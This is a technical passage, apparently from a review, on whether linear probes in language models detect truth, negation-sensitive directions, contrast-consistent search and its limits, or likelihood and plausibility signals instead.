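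In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated versions. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they transferred well only in the middle layers. Testing only on affirmative statements would not have shown that a middle layer was a better choice than layer 5.

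They also calculated how much of the truth-related variation lay along each direction:

| Layer of 32 | Along t_P | Along t_G | Probe trained on affirmative statements, tested on negated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | Inverted |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | Between inversion and transfer |
| 16 | Declining | Larger share | Transfers |

Variation along a direction grows with the square of its length, so the figures for layer 7 imply that t_P is about twice as long as t_G, as in the Cairo example. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing and not a lasting feature of how it represents truth.

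Marks and Tegmark's plots of a different model support this conclusion. The conclusion applies only to simple factual statements, because task difficulty and instructions also change the directions. Poulis and colleagues also tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Depth doesn't explain everything. Levinstein and Herrmann read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, where t_G should have been dominant, and their probes were still mostly inverted. They found that reading the full stop instead of the last word made little difference. More likely causes are the model, which is older than the others, and the probes, which were neural networks trained on messier statements. Bao and colleagues' tests also suggest that some weaker models never develop a shared direction for affirmative and negated statements.

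A small experiment in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also supports this. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (true and false, affirmative and negated) and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction t_G scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, where −1 means opposite and 0 means at right angles. If those two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. Llama 3.1 8B had already passed that stage halfway through its layers, so the timing seems to vary between models.

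The four-form design is clean because it uses the same facts in every condition, and the results fit the formula. But they come from one small model, so they confirm the inversion but don't show how common it is. Vicidomini also searched for the strongest contrast within true-false pairs of both polarities, without telling the method which pairs contained negations. The resulting direction nearly matched t_P (cosine 0.959) and had little in common with t_G (0.157). We should expect this wherever t_P is the longer direction, so a search without labels can easily find the wrong direction.

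### What does t_P encode?

The direction t_P carries a great deal of information about the facts, so it is incomplete to say that the model represents truth along t_G and that t_P is a nuisance feature. It is still reasonable to think of the two directions this way when building a lie detector, since careful training can remove t_P's influence.

Sentence polarity alone can't produce the near-zero AUROC that Poulis and colleagues report on negated statements, though they write that probes in early layers mainly capture polarity. Every sentence in the negated test set contains "not", so a probe that detected only that word would have no basis for ranking one sentence above another, and its AUROC would be 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a signal that differs between "Cairo is not in Peru" and "Cairo is not in Egypt".

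In the formula, the position along t_P depends on τ × p, so that signal is the truth value a sentence would have without the "not". It is +1 for both "Cairo is in Egypt" and "Cairo is not in Egypt", and −1 for both sentences about Peru.

Marks and Tegmark had already suggested a simpler feature with the same pattern, which they called "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, whatever a sentence says about them. In affirmative statements about cities, closely associated pairs appear in the true statements, but in negated statements they appear in the false ones. A probe that detected association would therefore seem to detect truth in affirmative statements but would fail on negated ones.

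If a model had both features, plots of the combined data would depend on how strongly each one varied. If association varied strongly and truth did not, true and false statements would separate in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. If both varied strongly, the two directions would be roughly at right angles. If only truth varied strongly, the directions would be the same. All three patterns appear in Llama 2 13B in this order, as one would expect if association came first and truth later.

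How closely the terms in a statement are associated is different from whether the statement is true without "not". For example, Sydney is closely associated with Australia and with the word "capital", but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. A direction that tracks association should score that sentence high, while one that tracks the truth of the un-negated claim should score it low. Statements about which country a city is in rarely separate the two, because the false ones usually name a country with no particular connection to the city.

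t_P may also encode the probability of the wording, whose correlation with truth also changes sign under negation. In Llama 2 70B, Marks and Tegmark found that a statement's log probability had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish translations and their negations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. We therefore cannot tell from the negation results whether t_P encodes association, likelihood or the truth of the claim without its "not".

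The model might reach t_G by combining two pieces of information. To judge "Cairo is not in Peru", it is enough to know whether Cairo is in Peru and whether the sentence contains a negation. In symbols, τ = (τ × p) × p. The position along t_P gives the first factor, τ × p, at least for simple statements. The second factor, p, is also easy to find. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes in the middle layers of several multilingual models identified polarity with perfect accuracy.

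On this view, t_P is an intermediate result that the model combines with polarity to get the truth value of the whole sentence. This would explain why t_P is strong before t_G and fades as t_G grows, but this order is only indirect evidence. A direct test would change the position along t_P in an early layer and check whether the position along t_G shifts in later layers, in opposite directions for affirmative and negated sentences.

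### Is t_G a single feature?

The negation results could also fit a model with no general truth direction. Any two vectors can be written as a sum and a difference. If t_A is the truth direction for affirmative statements and t_N the one for negated statements, then

t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

These directions exist even if t_A and t_N are unrelated. Suppose the model has one signal for the truth of affirmative statements, t_A = (1, 0), and a separate one for negated statements, t_N = (0, 1). Then t_G is (0.5, 0.5). True statements of either polarity score 0.5 along t_G and false ones score −0.5, so t_G classifies every statement correctly even though the model has no truth signal shared by both polarities.

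High scores for t_G on both affirmative and negated statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because two separate signals could also have produced the 0.954 that Vicidomini reports for negated statements.

Layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B is close to this ambiguous case, since t_G and t_P are about equally long there, which puts t_A and t_N nearly at right angles. In later layers t_P shrinks, so t_A and t_N point in nearly the same direction. Two unrelated signals would line up like this only by coincidence, so this finding is some of the best evidence that the model eventually uses a common direction for affirmative and negated statements, although Poulis and colleagues present it as a limit on the two-dimensional account.

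Even a direction shared by affirmative and negated statements may combine several narrower features. A reader of the LessWrong summary raised this possibility, giving the example of a feature that agrees with truth in English text but has the opposite sign in French. If all the training sentences are in English, t_G will include this feature, and the probe could fail on French just as earlier probes failed on "not". The combination t_G + t_P also looked like a single truth direction until researchers tested negations.

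Bürger replied that the team could not rule this out. In favour of t_G, Bürger noted that it came from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, but still worked on new topics, new types of statement, realistic lies and sentences with other final punctuation. Bürger added that many more tests would be needed to be confident that t_G is an elementary feature, "if something like that even exists".

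Each of these successes makes it less likely that t_G depends on a feature that reverses under that particular change, but they don't rule out failure under untested changes. For the French example, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* provides some indirect evidence. It found that polarity probes trained in one language worked well in most of the others it tested. Models therefore seem to share at least a representation of negation across languages, though this doesn't show that they share one of truth.

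To identify what truth probes measure, it is more important to know which explanations t_G rules out than whether it is elementary. True statements score higher than false ones along t_G in both affirmative and negated form, so t_G can't simply measure close association or the probability of the wording. The relation of each to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe for common belief would still pass all these negation tests, because people who accept that Cairo is in Egypt also reject the claim that it is not.

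## Can truth be found without labels?

A probe trained on labels can learn what people accept instead of what is true, so Burns and colleagues searched for truth using a logical property instead. A clear yes-no question has exactly one right answer, so a feature that represents truth should take opposite values for "Yes" and "No". They expected few other features to follow this rule, and designed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to find a feature that does.

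### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from a list of questions without their answers. A researcher turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For a film review, the two texts might end in "positive" and "negative". The researcher then runs both texts through the model and saves the activation at the last token of each.

The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the last word, "Yes" or "No", which has nothing to do with cats. The next step, normalization, is meant to remove this difference. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation, so both groups are centred on the same point.

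A linear probe then converts each normalized activation into a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes pairs in which neither output is close to 0.

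| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

To answer a question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, which counts as "Yes" because it is above 0.5.

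Levinstein and Herrmann point out that these outputs can't be the model's degrees of confidence. A probe that moves from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces its loss to almost zero, however uncertain the model is. At best, the outputs show which answer the model favours.

The method also doesn't establish which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that gets every answer backwards is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. A CCS probe therefore can't score below 50%, and the evaluation uses a little information from the labels.

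### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small by today's standards, on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. The models' own answers averaged 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the corrected answers.

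Another test came closer to separating what a model computes from what it outputs. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt, expecting the models to imitate the errors. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of a CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

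Many of the ten tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive or choosing the topic of an article, had little to do with facts about the world. On these tasks, a "true" text is one that ends in the correct category.

### Why the loss can't identify truth

The case for CCS depended on truth having an unusual logical structure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that every yes-no property of the questions has the structure CCS looks for.

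Their first theorem takes any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Define a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

- The consistency loss is (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0.
- The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- The probe's answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and its answers match h. Suppose h is 1 when a question has an even number of letters. The probe's answer is then "Yes" for "Are cats mammals?" (14 letters) and "Are cats birds?" (12), and "No" for "Are cats fish?" (11). Its loss is zero on all three. A real probe's outputs can't be exactly 0 or 1, but they can come as close as we like.

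The second theorem covers probes with nonzero loss, which real probes have. It replaces the original confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1, with min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)². With this correction, for any probe and any list of yes-no answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives exactly those answers.

The second probe outputs 1 − v instead of the first probe's v wherever the first probe's answer differs from the list. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The corrected loss stays at 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, but the answer changes from 0.85 ("Yes") to 0.15 ("No"). Since this works for any set of questions, a low loss is not evidence that the answers are right.

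Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. For any claim x,

Pr(x is true and commonly believed) + Pr(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

because exactly one of the two descriptions must hold. If the first has probability 0.7, the second has 0.3. A probe that scored a claim by the first description and its negation by the second would obey the rule for negation perfectly, although it would not be a probe for truth.

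A probe for "true and commonly believed" has to treat a statement and its negation differently. If it looked for that property in both, it would give low scores to a little-known truth and to its negation, and the consistency loss would penalize it. "Believed by most people", which Levinstein and Herrmann also mention, is a more natural alternative to truth because the same description works for both sentences.

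Defenders of CCS can reply that the theorems show only which probes could exist, not that training finds them or that they could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. It is hard to imagine a linear probe that counts letters, for example, so the practical question is which features training picks out.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and on two versions of a smaller model, T5. In each experiment they trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting weights. For comparison, they also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which does not enforce consistency, to the differences between the two activations in each pair.

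In the first experiment, half the film reviews' prompts, chosen at random, had "Banana" added to the end, and the other half had "Shed". Both texts in a contrast pair ended in the same word. The label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on Chinchilla to about 50%. PCA separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

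A word that appears in both texts can still affect the contrast between them because of the way features combine, as *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose that along some direction, the "positive" activation exceeds the "negative" one by 6 when the text ends in "Banana" and by 2 when it ends in "Shed". The average gap is 4, so normalization leaves gaps of +2 and −2. The direction now gives a clear contrast within every pair, and its sign depends only on the extra word.

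No real dataset would have such an odd feature, so the second experiment used a stated opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and the original T5, while the instruction-tuned T5 needed several.

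The probes may have found a representation of Alice's belief, but Farquhar and colleagues note that they would produce the same result if they had found a simpler feature, such as whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's opinion. The experiment shows that CCS can miss the correct answer, but it doesn't establish which feature CCS finds instead.

The third experiment only implied Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. Each test text ended with a possible answer from Alice. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics. PCA mostly gave the right topic.

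The evidence here is weaker than in the first two experiments. Neither version of T5 showed the same effect, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models. It is also debatable whether the probes were wrong. The final sentence had the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". Given the examples, the true version is the one in which Alice avoids the word "company", so a probe that tracked the literal truth of the sentence would have given the same answers.

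### The wording of the question

In the fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added no distraction and compared three prompts on questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt was plain, one told the model to interpret each question literally and not to fall for myths, and one presented the same instructions as given to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the label-free methods were more accurate with either of the instructed prompts than with the plain one. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such details of the prompt.

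Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on a model called Mistral 7B, with a different set of claims:

| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instructions | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A probe trained with labels (last row) did equally well on all three prompts, so the activations contained the information each time. The instructions seem to have made it more prominent and therefore easier to find without labels.

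### Low loss without truth

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on simple statements about science and companies paired with their negations, a closer match to the method's logic than film reviews are. They trained the probes on LLaMA 30B, the model they had used for their negation tests.

| Layer of 60 | CCS loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
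| 60 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |

Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across all their attempts, although the loss was always low. At layers 60 and 56, the probes had learned to detect negation, which normalization should have prevented. At layer 52, they had reduced the loss in some other way.

One reason may be that the probes in the table were small neural networks. Once the activations for affirmative and negated sentences are centred on the same point, a linear probe's raw scores have the same average for both groups. A neural network can still use other differences between the groups, such as how the activations spread out around that point. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results for the other versions they tried, so the type of probe probably isn't the whole explanation.

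CCS sometimes works on simple facts. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained linear CCS probes on Llama 2 7B and reached 99% on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and at least 91% on their number comparisons. On two harder datasets, which required the model to draw inferences, CCS did little better than chance.

### What the search is really looking for

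To see why the results vary so much, Schouten and Bloem removed each part of the loss in turn. These are the average accuracies over 30 random starts:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

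The consistency loss captures the idea behind CCS, but most of the accuracy comes from the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues included the confidence loss to stop the probe from giving every text 0.5. When Schouten and Bloem ruled out that solution in other ways, the consistency loss alone still did badly, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent it. A probe can give confident outputs most easily along a direction where the activations differ a lot, so the confidence loss steers the search towards the largest sources of variation.

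PCA finds large variation directly, which explains why it usually does about as well as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues note that PCA was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The two methods also agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. In practice, CCS finds truth when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is useful to know about models but has little to do with the laws of probability.

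Schouten and Bloem turned this into a diagnostic tool. For each direction v of length 1, they calculated the sum over all pairs of

(v · x⁺)(v · x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalized activations. The sum is very negative when the members of the pairs have large and opposite values along v. Linear algebra gives the most negative direction exactly, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on, with no random starting point. If one direction stands out from the rest, the pairs probably differ in only one important way.

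In one of the two datasets where CCS did badly, the task was to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, such as a host serving dinner to guests. Two directions stood out. The first separated unpleasant outcomes ("His guests went hungry") from pleasant ones ("His guests were gracious") and predicted the correct choice only 53% of the time. The second predicted it 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. The model had represented the right answer, but the choices often differed in mood too, and it represented mood more prominently.

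### What later versions repair

Cluster normalization, a method from Laurito and colleagues, deals with distractions like "Banana". It averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel most of the truth signal, and groups pairs whose averages are similar. It then normalizes each group separately. In the earlier example, it would subtract the gap of 6 from the "Banana" pairs and the gap of 2 from the "Shed" pairs, leaving nothing for a probe to find.

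On Mistral 7B, this normalization raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. It made almost no difference to the effect of prompt wording. It also can't, by design, remove features that may differ between the two members of a pair just as truth does, such as the mood of an outcome or whether most people accept an answer. Like truth, these features cancel out in the averaging, so the normalization leaves them in place.

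In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) changed the loss instead. Their method, contrast-consistent reflection, looks for a plane across which the two activations in each pair are mirror images. With the direction w = (1, 0), the mirror image of (−2, 3) is (2, 3). CCS would require only that the first numbers be opposite, whereas reflection also requires the second numbers to match. Training depends less on the random start, but they report that the method otherwise behaves much like CCS. A direction for mood could still meet both requirements if little else differed between the choices.

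Polarity-aware CCS, from Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, checks a probe's coherence after training. It takes a harmless statement and an opposed harmful one, adds "Yes" and "No" to each, and compares the four outputs. One of its two measures, the contradiction index, is

p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

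If the outputs for "Yes" are 0.85 and 0.88 and those for "No" are 0.15 and 0.12, the index is about 0.77, because the probe accepts two opposed statements. In large models, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, so the index is sensitive to negation. But Sadiekh and colleagues designed the measures to evaluate probes, not to improve them. In their illustration, the index is 0.17 for a probe that consistently accepts the safe statement and 0.20 for one that consistently accepts the harmful statement. Both probes are coherent, and the index doesn't show which is right.

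Schouten and Bloem used polarity more directly. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and looked for several directions at once. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked the truth of the statement without its "not", and the third tracked whether "not" was present. This method recovers the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions without training on labels, but they still had to choose the right and wrong countries and compare the directions with known answers to identify each one.

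More recent tests suggest that these problems also affect methods other than CCS. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1. One dataset contained political claims labelled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Most methods sorted the claims by leaning, which was more prominent, even when the prompt specified correctness. Extra punctuation or a character's agreement with a solution also reduced accuracy on mathematical problems.

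They also examined what happens when nearly all the training examples have the same answer, as when most computer commands in a security test are safe. CCS is vulnerable to this imbalance because its normalization subtracts the average gap between the "Yes" and "No" activations. Suppose this gap is +1 along the truth direction when the right answer is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No". If half the answers are "Yes", the average gap is 0 and normalization leaves the signal intact. If 99% are "Yes", the average gap is 0.98, so the remaining gaps are 0.02 and −1.98. The variance along the truth direction is then about 4% of its value in the balanced case, and the variance of other features can easily exceed it. If every answer is "Yes", normalization removes the signal completely.

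### Could more consistency conditions single out truth?

Burns and colleagues suggested using conjunctions to decide which end of a probe's scale means "true". Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A reversed probe would label A false but "A and B" true, which is impossible. This check exposes the reversal, which checking negations alone can't do.

The same rule can sometimes exclude common belief. Suppose one of three people accepts both p and q, another accepts only p, and the third only q. A majority accepts p and a majority accepts q, but only one person accepts "p and q". A probe that tracks majority opinion would then break the rule for "and", so claims that divide people could help separate truth from common belief.

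But logical rules alone cannot identify which claims are true. Three logically independent claims can be true or false in eight combinations, and all eight satisfy the rules. The rules determine the truth value of every compound sentence only once we know which combination holds. A person's beliefs can also satisfy the rules, however mistaken they are, as long as they are consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann argue more generally that even requiring all the axioms of probability would rule out only some of the other properties a probe might measure instead of truth.

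Burns suggested in 2022 that a model might contain only a few features that behave like truth. If so, researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

Some newer methods require more than logical consistency. The 2025 paper *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method that looks for a set of answers that the model can predict from one another. The model first labels every example. The method then repeatedly trains the model on most of the labels, relabels the remaining examples and removes any contradictions. This should exclude arbitrary lists of answers, because a model can't predict them from a pattern. It is less likely to exclude the answers that a particular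 community would give, because those are also consistent and often predictable.

Choosing between such candidates requires something besides coherence, and the obvious option is a limited number of labels. Canavan and colleagues combined label-free searches with labels from easier tasks, hoping the labels would exclude coherent but irrelevant features. The combinations sometimes did better than other methods, but none reliably overcame the problems.

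## The case for likelihood or plausibility

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so a model that processes "Paris is in Canada" has already estimated how probable "Canada" was after "Paris is in". A probe could separate this statement from "Paris is in France" just by detecting how unexpected the last word was. This explanation relies only on probabilities that every language model computes. Those probabilities should usually favor true statements, because people write down most facts far more often than the falsehoods that contradict them. The explanation also fits the one-layer model that Ravfogel and colleagues built. Its truth signal came from comparing the attribute it predicted with the attribute in the text, which is close to a measure of surprise.

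### Wording, situations and subjects

"Likelihood" and "plausibility" can refer to at least three properties. The easiest to define is the probability of the wording. A model gives each token u a probability based on the tokens before it, and the log probability of a statement with N tokens is the sum

log P(u₁) + log P(u₂ | u₁) + … + log P(u_N | u₁, …, u_(N−1))

If two statements differ only in their last word, the total probabilities a language model assigns them differ only because of that word. When statements differ in earlier words too, a rare name lowers the total whether or not the statement is true, so "Mâcon is in France" could be less probable than "Paris is in Canada".

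Plausibility depends on the situation a sentence describes rather than on the sentence itself. "Cairo is not in Peru" is an odd thing to write, but it describes an ordinary situation. Familiarity depends only on the subject, so Cairo may be very familiar to a model because it appears in thousands of training documents, while an invented city may appear in none.

Models represent some of these properties separately. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), researchers trained probes to recognise grammatical sentences, using only sentences that described plausible situations. On sentences about implausible situations, the probes' average accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. A probe that detects grammaticality therefore need not be detecting plausibility, so each version of the account needs its own test.

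### Probable wording and the word "not"

Negation provides the test for wording. The log probabilities that Marks and Tegmark measured in Llama 2 70B correlated positively with truth for affirmative statements and negatively for negated ones. From these correlations we can estimate how a probe that detected only the wording's probability would perform. Suppose half the statements are true, and that log probabilities follow bell curves of equal width for true and false statements. A correlation of r then implies

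AUROC = Φ(√2 · r / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Statements | Correlation of log probability with truth | Expected AUROC of a wording probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | Almost 1 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

These estimates are rough because real log probabilities won't follow bell curves exactly. But they show that a wording probe would look like an excellent truth probe until it was tested on statements containing "not".

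Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. They had LLaMA 13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, such as forum questions about Python, and ended each with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. These probes classified Spanish translations accurately but did worse than guessing on datasets where probable statements tended to be false. This control is less exact than the correlations because an unlikely last token in a forum post may break the grammar or formatting, whereas ending "Paris is in" with "Canada" breaks neither.

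Researchers can also separate truth from likelihood without using "not". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* describes a dataset in which earlier text in the prompt makes the model more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. Such cases are useful because, as Jayabahu states for truth probes in general, only cases where two candidate targets disagree can show which one a probe measures. Bao and colleagues had tried something similar by giving models five worked examples, three of them with wrong answers, but this hardly affected their probes. That result counts against the wording account, though three wrong examples may not have made the wrong answers more probable than the right ones.

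### Why does a direction from probable text change verdicts?

One of Marks and Tegmark's interventions supports the view that truth probes measure how probable the wording is. They used probable and improbable text to find directions in Llama 2 13B's activations, then tested how these directions affected the model's verdicts about Spanish translations. The direction found by difference of means had an effect of 0.70 in shifting verdicts from false to true and 0.54 from true to false. But the direction found by logistic regression on the same text had effects of only 0.05 and 0.08.

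The way they scaled the directions may explain part of this gap. Write δ for the difference between the average activations for probable and improbable text. The difference-of-means intervention adds δ itself. For logistic regression with weights w, their scaling rule gives

w (w · δ) / |w|²

This is the projection of δ onto w, which can't be longer than δ. For example, if δ = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the logistic regression step is (3, 0), which has length 3 instead of 5 and omits δ's second component.

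The full step δ includes every feature that differs on average between the two kinds of text. An improbable ending often makes a passage false or nonsensical, so δ may carry some information about truth. Alternatively, the model's output may depend partly on the probability it assigns to the Spanish and English words occurring together. Marks and Tegmark ran the intervention only on affirmative translations, where probability and truth almost coincide, so their results fit both explanations.

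Negated translations could test whether δ contains a truth signal or strengthens the expected link between words. "The Spanish word 'silla' does not mean 'chair'" is false, although 'silla' and 'chair' are closely linked. If δ strengthens that link and the model then applies "not", adding δ should push the verdict further towards FALSE. If δ contains a truth signal, adding it should push the verdict towards TRUE. Until someone runs this test, the intervention shows only that something associated with probable text influences verdicts on affirmative statements.

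### Unusual wording weakens the truth signal

A truth signal could also depend on wording without measuring its probability. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, translation, negation and the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity:

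exp(−(average log probability per token))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. New probes were trained on each altered version, so a fall in AUROC reflects a change in the activations and not a probe's failure to transfer.

On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and generally did worse as perplexity rose. Of the ten models, the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline, and Gemma-3 4B had almost none.

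Haller and colleagues conclude that models depend on superficial resemblance to their training text when they assess statements. That is different from claiming that truth probes measure likelihood. A typo in a city's name can prevent a model from recognising the city and therefore from recalling its country. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, but the model had answered them in their original wording, so the typos could still have interfered.

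The results for translation into French and Spanish fit the likelihood account poorly. Translation didn't measurably raise perplexity, but it reduced AUROC more than the other changes did at the same perplexity. Negation left both perplexity and AUROC almost unchanged. This doesn't count for or against the likelihood account, because a probe newly trained on negated statements could use likelihood with its sign reversed.

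### Do models represent plausible events?

The plausibility account requires models to have a signal for how normal or possible a situation is, and they do. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used four categories of event in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations at the full stops of matched sentences and averaged the differences to get a direction. The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). All four kinds of sentence are about equally rare in ordinary text, so frequency alone does little to distinguish them.

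Lepori and colleagues then tested the directions on other collections of sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted sentences as well as the models' own sentence probabilities did, and sometimes far better. The advantage was clearest for sentences such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", where the wrong word is closely related to the topic. The models systematically assigned this kind of nonsense a higher probability than "funded by the traveler", but the directions did not rank it higher.

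They also compared the directions with human judgements. For each event, they used Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict the share of people who would call it possible, after fitting the prediction to people's answers about the other events. They made a second prediction from the model's sentence probabilities.

| "Someone is about to..." | People who called it possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
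|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Beyond these six examples, the directions also predicted people's answers better than sentence probabilities did across whole datasets. The direction between probable and improbable events correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was, and less with their ratings of other qualities, such as grammaticality or how easy the sentence was to picture. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had found that sentence probabilities also broadly match people's ratings, so the internal directions improve on the probabilities more than they contradict them.

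The distinctions appear in the same order as models get larger, as training proceeds and as activations pass through the layers. Inconceivable events separate from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Even a fairly early layer may therefore contain a signal that separates sense from nonsense, and a truth probe trained on carelessly chosen data could use it.

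A direction that tracks which kinds of event usually happen can't explain the results on Marks and Tegmark's city statements. A city being in one country is as normal as a city being in another, so "The city of Baghdad is in China" doesn't describe an unusual kind of situation the way "cleaning a cloud" does. Such a direction would have almost no basis for separating the true city statements from the false ones, but truth probes separate them nearly perfectly.

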